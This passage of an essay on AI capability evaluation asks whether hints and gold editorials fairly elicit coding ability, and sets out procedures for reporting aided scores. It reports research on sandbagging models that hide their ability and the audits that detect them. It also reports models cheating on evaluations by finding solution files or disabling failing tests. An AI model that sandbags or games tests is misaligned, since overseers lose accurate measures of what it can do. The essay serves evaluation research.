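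Removing these notes lowered the success rate from 89.1% to 66.4% for one model and from 55.5% to 16.0% for another. For the strongest of the three it made almost no difference (99.2% and 97.5%). A model could learn the same information by running a tool and looking at the result, so the notes mainly save effort. They are harmless in a test of whether a model can plan a task, but they would be spoilers in a test of how well it explores unfamiliar tools.

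Rai also gave the models the exact list of tools used in the reference solution. That list "leaks the task plan", so Rai used the resulting scores only as an upper limit.

In other tasks, the detail that a model can't guess is part of the solution. Dan and colleagues found tests that check how the developers happened to write their code, rather than what the code does. A correct program fails these tests without a hint, and a hint detailed enough to prevent that would give away the solution. Dan and colleagues removed these tasks from the benchmark.

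## Whether hints are a fair way to elicit capability

Evaluators who give a model a hint often defend it as elicitation. This defence holds only if the hint brings out an ability the model already has, rather than substituting for one it lacks. Published guidance on testing AI models helps to distinguish the two cases, although it was written mostly with other kinds of help in mind.

### How evaluators define elicitation

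METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published example guidelines for elicitation (METR, 2024). The goal is a score that shows what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", such as better prompts, better tools and some extra training. Evaluators read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
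|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches the run and lets it continue, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Tries to reduce such failures on practice tasks, but doesn't correct them in the test |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or works on it in practice tasks and then leaves it alone |

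When a model fails a task for lack of a hint, METR calls the failure spurious if the hint is a fact or advice that applies generally, such as the current date or how the model's tools work. If the advice is specific to one task, the failure is real. The test is whether a single piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would solve the problem. "Check the time limit before you choose a method" meets this test, but "Use dynamic programming" does not, because it would mislead the model on many other problems.

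Read literally, this test would allow a single piece of text that contains the editorials for every problem in a benchmark. METR's separate practice tasks prevent this. If evaluators write their advice while working on the practice tasks and then use it unchanged on the test tasks, the advice can't contain the test tasks' solutions.

METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them. Its *autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model's capability if they wrongly treat some of its failures as spurious.

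The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it asks developers to minimise under-elicitation, which means measuring less than the model can do. They can do this by adjusting computing time, tools, prompts and the software around the model, or by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). At a minimum, developers must match two things:

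- the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model
- the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including similar tools

The Code's glossary, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and related properties, so that developers can measure everything the model could likely attain. This definition covers more than bringing out what a model already has, because it includes capabilities that users could add with a better tool. The Code does not list hints among its elicitation methods, though a developer could argue that they count as prompt engineering.

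Developers mostly change test conditions without adding information about the solution. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model can generate in cybersecurity tests, and pass@5 scores in tests involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

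### Eliciting, teaching and giving the answer

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition for judging hints. A model has a capability if it shows that capability in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide it. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

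Whether a gold editorial (a correct solution write-up) is a fair hint depends on the capability being tested. It is unfair in a test of how well a model finds algorithms, because it gives the algorithm away. In a test of how well a model codes a known algorithm, the editorial is part of the task, since the model needs to be told which algorithm to code.

Teaching is different again, because it gives a model knowledge or skills that it lacked and can use on later problems. The three kinds of help differ in what they contain and how far their effects spread:

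| Kind of help | What it contains | Where the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | Little or nothing about how to do the task | On the whole range of tasks where it underperformed |
| Teaching | General knowledge or methods the model lacked | On many tasks, including new ones |
| Giving the answer | All or part of one solution | On that task |

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. A single example is unlikely to teach a model to program, so a large improvement from one example suggests the model already had the ability, but a long training run can build the ability from scratch. Between these extremes, it is often hard to tell which has happened.

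*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to write such claims precisely:

f|_A ≈ g

A model has a capability over a particular domain, the set of inputs on which it reliably exercises that capability. In an unaided programming test, the inputs are problem statements, and the capability is turning a statement into an accepted program. Adding an editorial changes the inputs to pairs of statements and editorials. Models solved many problems only when given gold editorials, so success on the pairs doesn't imply success on the statements alone.

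The same paper distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. Evaluators often don't say which claim they are making. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that researchers had barely examined what it means for a model to be able to do something, even as regulators began to rely on the idea.

### The case for hints

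The argument for treating aided success as evidence of capability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capability is what a model can do under good conditions.
2. If a model's failed attempt is one correction away from success, the failure understates what the model can do.
3. A hint removes the obstacle.
4. Therefore the aided score shows the model's capability.

Shi and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss their tutoring experiment, in which GPT-4 solved 13 of 15 USACO problems it had failed without a tutor. They point out that two models can fail the same problem even though one is "one correction away" and the other has fundamentally misunderstood it. A pass rate counts both failures the same. They also suggest that GPT-4 has further reasoning abilities that human feedback may have "unlocked".

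### How good the conditions can be

Most researchers would agree that performance can fall short of ability. If a model fails a programming task because a bug cut off its instructions, for example, the failure is not evidence that it can't program. Linguists have long separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it, and *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) applies the distinction to AI.

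The objection is that "good conditions" has no natural limit. Putting an accepted program in the prompt would count as good conditions, and almost any model could then pass by copying it. Allowing only reasonable prompts, in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, answers the objection, but then nobody can settle whether a hint is fair before saying which capability the test is for.

Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so a low score never proves that a model lacks a capability. A supporter of hints can always say that the right prompt might have worked. That possibility is a good reason to try harder before declaring a capability absent, but it isn't evidence that the model has it.

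### Whether one correction is a short distance

The length of a correction is weak evidence of how close the model was to finding it, because a short correction can be hard to find. In the seating problem, the short sentence "the students can never change their order" contains much of the idea. Most contest problems look close to solved once somebody writes down the missing observation, because problem setters like solutions that are simple to state.

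Shi and colleagues let GPT-4 revise its programs for five rounds, using only the results on the sample tests, but its score stopped rising after three. Many of the programs that still failed may have needed only one more correction, but the extra rounds didn't produce it.

Comparing a hint with extra attempts gives a rough measure of how far the model was from solving the problem unaided. Suppose a model considers eight methods equally promising, and only one works. A hint that names the right method saves the model up to seven failed attempts, so one attempt with the hint should succeed about as often as the best of eight unaided attempts that each use a different method. If the model does much better than that with the hint, the hint contained something the model would not have tried.

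In Li and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, a one-sentence hint helped less than nine extra attempts without hints. A step-by-step description helped more, and a single program written with one succeeded about twice as often as the best of ten written without hints. Those ten programs were probably similar to one another, though, so a more varied set of ten might have narrowed the gap.

The premise that failures differ is right, and the tutoring experiment is good evidence for it, because only GPT-4 could use the tutor's comments. This shows a real ability to understand a criticism and repair a program. Working out what is wrong with the program is a separate ability, and the tutor did that part.

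### The tutor who knows the answer

Treating a hint as the removal of an obstacle assumes that it does nothing else. A tutor who has read the solution can also lead a model to the intended method without ever stating it, by objecting to wrong guesses and accepting right ones. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the tutors' written instructions were to "guide the model towards the right answer" without giving away details of the solution. The instructions set no limit on conversation between one program and the next.

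Rules about what a tutor can say don't fully prevent the tutor from giving away information, because the choice of when to speak also carries information. A tutor who asks "are you sure about that step?" only about the wrong step reveals where the error is, while asking it about every step would not.

A tutor without the solution would better test whether hints elicit capability. Yang and colleagues came close to this by using o1-mini as the tutor, and its help produced only about a third of the gain when it had no notes or accepted solutions. Even that smaller gain isn't pure elicitation, because o1-mini could work out some of the answers itself.

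The reply is that steering can't fully explain GPT-4's success, since the same tutoring rules didn't help GPT-3.5. But this supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 could solve most of these problems together with a person who knew the solutions. The word "unlocked" fits the cases where GPT-4 had a suitable method and needed to be told that its program had a bug. Where the tutor pointed to the method, the success doesn't show that GPT-4 could have found that method on its own.

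### Experiments on models with hidden abilities

Researchers can test elicitation directly if they know that a model has an ability it is not showing. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

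In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was made to hide its ability by answering like Pythia-1B, a far smaller model. The test covered 3,837 short programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve. In other experiments, models were made to hide their ability to do mathematics, answer multiple-choice questions and explain mistakes in code.

Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single worked solution often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The method worked less well for explaining mistakes in code, where scores stayed well below the scores achieved with the password.

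The improvement also spread to problems unlike the examples. After the researchers locked several areas of mathematics, fine-tuning on one area restored the model's performance in the others. Examples from one area can't contain the answers to problems in another, so this is strong evidence that the training uncovered an existing ability.

Without correct examples, the researchers could still reward the model for correct answers. This often worked when the locked model sometimes produced a good answer to reward, but failed when it produced random text.

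In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, or hid their ability during an evaluation. A blue team had to identify those two. The password that unlocked each sandbagging model's hidden ability could not contain any information about how to do the task, so it could only elicit ability the model already had.

The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, but prompting was unreliable, and some prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging ones. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to apply the method to every test.

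The same experiment shows that a demonstration can do more than uncover an ability:

- One sandbagging model gained about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges after fine-tuning, but only 13 with its password.
- Two honest models each gained 10 points on one of the tests.
- In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning series of moves.

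The blue team also chose the stage of training with the highest test score, which inflates every gain. But a simpler explanation for the tic-tac-toe result is that the example contained the answer, so a model could win by copying it.

A method that only uncovers hidden ability should raise the scores of models that are hiding ability and leave honest models almost unchanged. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested a method with roughly this property. They prompted models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then switched off a few attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. They chose the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when the model was deliberately underperforming. This recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered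 the accuracy of honest models by at most 1.25 percentage points.

The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for models told to underperform.

| Model | No help | Five worked examples | Examples, with some heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 19.4% |

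Five worked examples greatly helped Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B worse. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25%, so a score as low as 15.6% may mean that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

Fine-tuning was also less dependable than the earlier work suggested. On two Mistral models locked with a password, five worked examples in the prompt gave scores of 57.8% and 51.4%, while fine-tuning the whole model gave 28.2% and 17.8%. Fine-tuning did better than the examples on models whose abilities the researchers had suppressed by another method. A small number of training examples may partly explain the low fine-tuning scores, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed many for multiple-choice questions. Evaluators who rely on one elicitation method can miss an ability that another would find.

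### What these experiments mean for hints

The locked models strongly support the premise that a poor score can conceal a capability, but they are much weaker support for using hints. Most of the successful examples were solutions to other problems, so the model still had to solve the test problem itself. An editorial explains the problem that the model is about to attempt, so it resembles the tic-tac-toe example more than the password.

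A higher score with an editorial also doesn't show that a model was hiding its ability. In the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, gold editorials raised the scores of all 19 models, and there is no sign that any of them was hiding its ability. Some may have underperformed for innocent reasons, such as an unsuitable prompt, but the simplest explanation for most of the gain is that the editorials supplied methods the models had not found.

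None of the three experiments gave a locked model a hint about the problem it was attempting. A researcher could test such a model with and without its password, and with and without an editorial in each case. If the editorial alone raised the score as much as the password did, it would still be unclear whether it had brought out the model's hidden ability or made that ability unnecessary. Giving the editorial to the unlocked model is the informative test, because any further gain must come from the editorial's content or from overcoming some other weakness that the password doesn't remove.

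Artificially locked models may also be easier to unlock than real ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to do the task well before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover. Small models that learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability. A current model that fails a contest problem probably isn't hiding anything, so these results are weak evidence of how often ordinary failures conceal an ability.

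### Three questions about any aid

The definitions and experiments suggest three questions for deciding whether an aid is fair:

- **Could someone write the aid without knowing the solution?** METR has a similar test for bad habits such as giving up early. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct them.
- **Would real users have it?** The Code's requirement to match the expected use of a model makes the same point.
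- **What claim is the score meant to support?** An aid can be a spoiler for one claim and an ordinary part of the task for another.

The table applies them to eight kinds of aid.

| Aid | Could someone write it without the solution? | Would users have it? | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format instructions | Yes | Yes | The model solves problems from their statements |
| Textbook | Yes | Usually | The model solves problems with general reference material |
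| Solved similar problems | Yes, if nobody uses the solution to choose them | Often | The model solves problems that resemble known ones |
| Own editorial | Yes, the model writes it | Yes, for the cost of more computing | The model solves problems when it plans first |
| Stronger model's plan | Yes, but the stronger model must find a solution | Only with access to that model | The two models solve problems together |
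| Algorithm tag | Rarely | Rarely, for a new problem | The model can apply a technique that someone has named |
| Gold editorial | No | Only for published problems or with an expert's help | The model can turn a correct plan into a program |
| Web search that finds the editorial | No | Yes, for published problems | The model can find and use a published solution |

Format instructions are the easiest hints to justify. If a model fails because it printed "Yes" where the judge required "YES", telling it the correct format removes a spurious failure and reveals nothing about the algorithm. METR likewise treats ambiguous instructions as a fault in the task, which is consistent with the distinction between clarifications and spoilers in repository tasks.

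Giving the model a textbook is almost as easy to justify, as long as the model gets the whole book or searches it itself. If an evaluator reads the solution and then provides the chapter on shortest paths, the choice of chapter reveals the type of algorithm needed, just as an algorithm tag would. An automatic search like the one Shi and colleagues used avoids this because it doesn't use the solution.

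Giving a model solved problems similar to the task requires the same care, plus a check on how similar they are. A search can unintentionally turn up an easier version of the same task, whose solution contains most of the answer. Human contestants sometimes have the same luck, so the result still fairly measures performance with a library of past problems, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar problem.

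### Where the questions conflict

Asking whether someone could write an aid without knowing the solution is not enough to judge whether the aid is fair. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote plans for weaker models without seeing any official solution, so its plans pass this test, yet they gave those models the same kind of help as an expert's editorial. A better test is whether someone could write the aid without knowing or finding the solution. The plans fail this test as aids to the weaker models, although each pair of models together had no outside help.

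An editorial written by the model under test doesn't raise this problem, because the model still solves the task unaided. That is no longer true if someone checks several of its editorials against the solution and passes on only the correct one, because the selection reveals which of its ideas was right.

An algorithm tag gives away part of the solution, even though it is short and often doesn't help, because the person who adds it normally knows how to solve the problem. A tag isn't fair just because it failed to help GPT-3.5, since a stronger model might use the same tag to solve the problem. Whether a hint is fair depends on what it contains and what the test is for.

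The conflict is sharpest with web search. Most people who use a coding assistant can let it search the internet, so a test without search may understate what they will get. But if the model finds the editorial, it has the complete method for a problem it was supposed to solve. Its score is then fair evidence for a user who wants working code for a known problem, but poor evidence that the model would solve an unpublished one. This is true even if the model found the editorial without human help, though finding it shows some skill at searching.

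Whether hints are fair depends on what the test is meant to show. A company whose engineers write detailed designs can fairly include gold editorials in its test, but the results wouldn't support a claim that a model has matched human contestants.

### Hints in tests of dangerous abilities

The usual worry about giving a model help is that it will overstate the model's ability, which matters if a developer wants to advertise the model. In a safety test, the developer is trying to rule out a danger, so it should worry more about understating that ability. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, under-elicitation can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without suitable safeguards, monitoring or limits on access. Overestimates also cause problems, such as unnecessary restrictions, but a developer may reasonably prefer those.

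Most advice for these tests does not recommend giving hints. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving models suitable tools and many attempts, reading transcripts for spurious failures and, ideally, training the model on similar tasks. In some cybersecurity tests, developers also give the model a rough plan of the attack or part of the code for it. They use the result to estimate how dangerous the model would be if someone else supplied that help.

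Suppose an attack has three steps, and a model succeeds at them 10%, 80% and 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack in

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%

of unaided attempts. If the evaluator supplies the first step, the figure rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The difference shows that the first step is the main barrier. It also warns the developer that an attacker who can already do that step would find the model very useful, and that a modest improvement in the next model could remove the barrier altogether.

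The 64% is fair evidence of what an attacker with that expertise could do with the model, and the Code's instruction to match the skills of people likely to misuse the model supports testing this case. It would be wrong to report the figure as the model's chance of carrying out the attack alone.

Failure with a hint is the more reassuring result, because a model that can't complete an attack even with a good plan is less likely to do so without one. Developers can use this to set a rough upper limit on the risk, provided the hint is at least as helpful as anything a real attacker could bring and doesn't distract the model, as some hints have done in programming tests. The model must also be trying to succeed. A sandbagging model can fail even with a good plan, so hints can't replace fine-tuning and other methods of uncovering hidden ability.

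Poor demonstrations can similarly weaken a risk test. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers often left a locked model far below its real ability, however many examples they used. They therefore regard such tests as weaker evidence that a model is safe.

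Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that the Code also calls for safety margins when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. A score with hints can help set that margin. If a model does much better once it has a plan, a developer has reason to add safeguards before the model can write the plan itself.

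## How to test and report aided and unaided performance

Whether an aid is fair depends on the claim being tested, so an evaluator should decide on the claim before choosing the aid. The rest of the procedure separates the effect of the aid from other things that can change a score, such as a longer prompt, an extra attempt or luck.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim. "This model can find and code solutions to regional contest problems" calls for an unaided test. "This model can code a method that an expert has explained" calls for gold editorials.
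2. Choose the problems, prompts, programming language, number of attempts and token limit before seeing any final scores.
3. Run the unaided condition on every problem.
4. Run each aided condition on every problem, starting with the aid that reveals least and using a new conversation each time.
5. Report each condition separately, with the exact text supplied, who wrote it and what that author had seen.

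Evaluators usually need to try out prompts before fixing them, and they should do this on problems that won't count toward the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes the UK, the US and the EU, calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the problems for tuning and the rest for the final score. With 83 problems, the final score would rest on only 17 to 25, too few for a precise result. Tuning the prompts on problems from other contests makes more sense for a set this small.

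Running the unaided condition first affects the evaluator, though not a model that starts each conversation afresh. An evaluator who has already seen a large gain from editorials has less reason to fix a poor unaided prompt, even though that prompt makes the gain look larger.

Evaluators should give the aid on every problem, including those the model solved without it. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 problems. It will fail about ten on the first run and solve about five of those ten on a second run without any help. An evaluator who supplied hints only for the failed problems would credit the hints with all five, and would also miss any problems that the hints caused the model to fail.

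Each level of aid should repeat the previous level and add something. For the seating problem, the first level could be "use dynamic programming", the second could add that the students' order never changes, and the third could be the full gold editorial. A change in score between two levels is then easier to trace to the added text.

Researchers should report what the hint writer knew about the solution, because "Use dynamic programming" is reliable information from the person who set the problem but a guess from someone who has read only the problem statement. If a language model wrote the hints, researchers should also include its prompt and state whether anyone discarded the bad hints.

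### Controls and what each one rules out

Adding a gold editorial gives the model new information and makes the prompt longer. In the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, the prompt also included an instruction to follow the editorial exactly. Six controls help to separate the effects of these changes.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of the same length | A longer prompt changed the score |
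| A plausible but wrong editorial | The model ignored what the editorial said |
| The model's own editorial | Planning first produced the gain |
| Unpublished problems | The model recalled a solution |
| Equal token budgets | The model had more room to think |
| An audit for leaked code | The model copied part of the program |

The editorial for another problem that needs a different technique is a good irrelevant text, because its style matches that of the real editorial. If the model scores lower with this text than it does unaided, the extra text is distracting it, and the gain from the real editorial understates the value of the information in it. As with a wrong editorial, the prompt must leave the model free to ignore the text.

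The wrong editorial should be correct except at one decisive point, such as the advice to count the students of each type in the seating problem. The evaluator should implement the wrong method and check that it fails the hidden tests, because a faulty method can pass. If the wrong editorials lower the score and the correct ones raise it, the model is using their content. If the wrong ones have no effect, the model may be ignoring editorials or checking them carefully, and the evaluator has to read its programs to find out which.

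An editorial the model wrote itself is a useful control because Hadhoud and colleagues used the same coding prompt for both kinds of editorial, so the instruction to follow the editorial can't explain the difference between them. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 26 more problems with gold editorials than it did unaided, and 24 more than it did with its own editorials.

Unpublished problems reduce the risk of recall in every condition, including the one with wrong editorials. The evaluator should keep the editorials private too, or developers may train later models on them.

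Token budgets can greatly change a comparison. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Under the standard time limit, GPT 5.4's score differed by 20 percentage points depending on the software that connected it to its tools. With more time, that gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that raising compute limits changed the capability it measured in AI agents.

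Writing an editorial first gives a model two responses instead of one. Claude Sonnet 4 could use up to 32,000 tokens in a response, so it had up to 64,000 for each problem in the own-editorial condition. A matched unaided condition would let the model write a draft program and then a final one, with the same total limit. A gold editorial can also save tokens the model would have used to look for a method. This is a real benefit of the editorial, but evaluators should report how many unaided runs reached the limit, because a higher limit might have produced some of the same gain.

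An audit for leaked code should cover the aid and the computer the model works on. The auditor checks the aid for code, pseudocode and exact details of the hidden tests. The evaluator can keep problems whose editorials include such material, as the one for "Dependency Flood" does, but should report the score with and without those problems.

The auditor checks the computer for anything that could give the answer away, because an unaided score means little if the model had the solution on disk. NAAIMES warns that models may find solution files left in the testing environment, search for answers online or disable failing tests. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

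### How precise a score on 83 problems is

A score on 83 problems is an estimate of how the model would do on similar problems. Its standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true figure:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For GPT-5's unaided score of 67.5%, the standard error is √(0.675 × 0.325 / 83), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side, from 57% to 78%. The formula assumes that the problems are independent, but problems from the same contest often share authors and style, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

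Comparing two conditions requires a different calculation, because the model attempted the same problems in both. Only the problems whose outcome changed are evidence of which condition is better. These are the problems the model gained (failed unaided but solved with aid) and those it lost (solved unaided but failed with aid).

With gold editorials, o3's total rose from 43 problems to 53. Its totals for each level of difficulty are consistent with anything from 10 problems gained and none lost to 30 gained and 20 lost. The table shows how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven, in either direction, if the editorials made no difference and each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

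| Gained | Lost | Net gain | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 4% |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 20% |

Both rows show the same net gain, but it is strong evidence that the editorials helped in the top row and weak evidence in the bottom one. The bottom row would also mean that the editorials made o3 fail nearly half of the problems it could solve alone, and somebody should read the failed programs to find out why.

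A net change near zero can conceal many gains and losses that cancel out. GPT-5 solved one more problem with its own editorials than without them. Its net change was a loss of one problem in the easiest third, zero in the middle third and a gain of two in the hardest. It therefore gained at least two problems and lost at least one, but the totals would also fit 22 gained and 21 lost. A report should give the number of problems gained and the number lost, and preferably the result for every problem.

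### Why one run is not enough

Some gains and losses appear even when nothing has changed. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 problems, always solves 40 others, and never solves the remaining 23, two unaided runs will disagree on about ten of the 20, which will look like about five gains and five losses. The two totals will typically differ by about three problems, so a gain of two or three in a single comparison is weak evidence that an aid helped.

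NAAIMES notes that outputs still vary between runs when a model is set to choose its most likely next word each time, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. The evaluator should therefore run every condition several times, including the unaided one, and compare the share of runs that succeed on each problem. With five runs per condition, the typical chance difference in this example falls from about three problems to 1.4.

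Running the same problems more times does not replace testing more problems. In the same example, going from one run to five reduces the standard error of the overall score only from 5.4 to 4.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 83 problems the evaluator chose. Extra runs help most when the evaluator wants to know whether an aid changed the results on these particular problems.

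An evaluator who has repeated results for several models can use a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate the difficulty of each problem and how much different sources contribute to the variation in results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

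### A worked report for Claude Sonnet 4

Hadhoud and colleagues published enough detail about Claude Sonnet 4's results to fill in most of a report, which begins with the conditions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model solve contest problems alone, after writing a plan, and with an expert's explanation? |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4, through Anthropic's own service, with up to 32,000 tokens per response and a reasoning budget of 22,000 |
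| Problems | 83 from seven contests: 34 with private editorials and 49 from public repositories |
| Attempts | One C++ program per problem in each condition, with no tools and no revision |
| Text in every condition | The problem statement, with its time and memory limits |
| Own editorial | Written by Claude Sonnet 4, which had seen only the problem |
| Gold editorial | Written by the problem's setter or tester, who knew the solution |
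| Added instruction | With either editorial: follow it exactly |
| Controls missing | Repeated runs, irrelevant text, wrong editorials, equal total token budgets |

The results follow, with the unaided score first.

| Condition | Solved | Score | Standard error | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 14 of 83 | 16.9% | 4.1 points | |
| Own editorial | 16 of 83 | 19.3% | 4.3 points | +2 |
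| Gold editorial | 40 of 83 | 48.2% | 5.5 points | +26 |

Reports should give the numbers of problems gained and lost beside each net change. When they don't, the totals for each level of difficulty still limit what those numbers could be. With its own editorials, Claude Sonnet 4 gained between 2 and 16 problems and lost between 0 and 14. Even with the most favourable split, two gained and none lost, a difference this large would arise by chance 50% of the time, so the result is no evidence that writing an editorial helped.

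With gold editorials, the model solved between 26 and 38 problems it had failed without them, and failed between none and 12 it had previously solved. Even the least favourable split, 38 gained and 12 lost, would arise by chance about once in 3,300 comparisons, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The size of the gain, 31 points, is less certain, with a 95% range of 21 to 41 if the model lost no problems and 16 to 47 if it lost 12.

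The last table gives a sentence that each figure supports and one that it does not.

| Figure | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 unaided | "Claude Sonnet 4 solved 16.9% of these problems from the statement alone, with one C++ program each." | "Claude Sonnet 4 can't solve the other 69 problems." |
| 16 with its own editorial | "In one run, writing an editorial first made little difference to the total." | "Claude Sonnet 4 programs better when it plans first." |
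| 40 with the gold editorial | "Claude Sonnet 4 solved 48.2% of the problems when it had an expert's editorial and an instruction to follow it." | "Claude Sonnet 4 can solve about half of the problems in regional contests." |
| Net gain of 26 | "Supplying gold editorials with that instruction raised the total by 26 problems." | "Claude Sonnet 4 lacked the idea for exactly 26 problems." |
| 43 failed with the gold editorial | "More than half of its programs still failed when it had a correct explanation." | "Claude Sonnet 4 lacks the coding skill for 43 problems." |

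The unsupported claim that the model solves half of the problems is the easiest one to make by accident, because the writer only has to omit that the model was given the editorial. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the aid in the same sentence as any aided score, including in headlines and summaries. Averaging the three scores would be worse, since the resulting 28.1% would not be the model's score under any tested condition.

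### Official guidance on documenting a test

Official guidance on testing and reporting is new and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, AI 800-2, which the agency released in January 2026 and opened for comment until 31 March. The draft covers how to define objectives, choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST says consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". In August 2026 it released another draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that design their own evaluations.

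NAAIMES published its guidance in July 2026 and based it partly on AI 800-2. It asks evaluators to keep a detailed record of each test:

- the version of the model and the company that runs it, because the same model can perform differently with different providers
- the prompts, reasoning effort and other settings
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and why
- the number of attempts and the method of combining them into a score
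- the settings that the evaluators tried and rejected, with their reasons
- full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, labelled by the purpose of each run

It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the objectives and experiments before collecting data. This would stop an evaluator from trying several kinds of hints and reporting only the one that helped most.

A record of the prompts would include the text of any hint, but it wouldn't necessarily show who wrote the hint or whether they had seen the solution, so evaluators have to add those details. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still describe an aided score as unaided.

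### Reporting help that nobody planned

A model sometimes receives help by mistake, and a report should disclose that too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

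The institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start and adds that the simulation had no security team watching. The models' safeguards were also off, but that was a deliberate choice about what to measure. The extra access was more like an accidental hint, because it may have spared the models some of the work the test was meant to measure.

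With the disclosure, readers can tell that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off, no active defenders and extra starting access. They can't tell how often it would have succeeded from the intended starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough, and the newer models' lead over it is still valid.

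The best remedy for unplanned help is to correct the error and repeat the runs. If that would cost too much, the evaluator can read the transcripts and report how many successful runs used the help. Runs that never used it are reasonable evidence of unaided performance, and those that depended on it belong with the aided results.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable because the model didn't cause the problem, but a claim about "every completed run" is clearer if the report also says that the model completed 11 of 12 runs.

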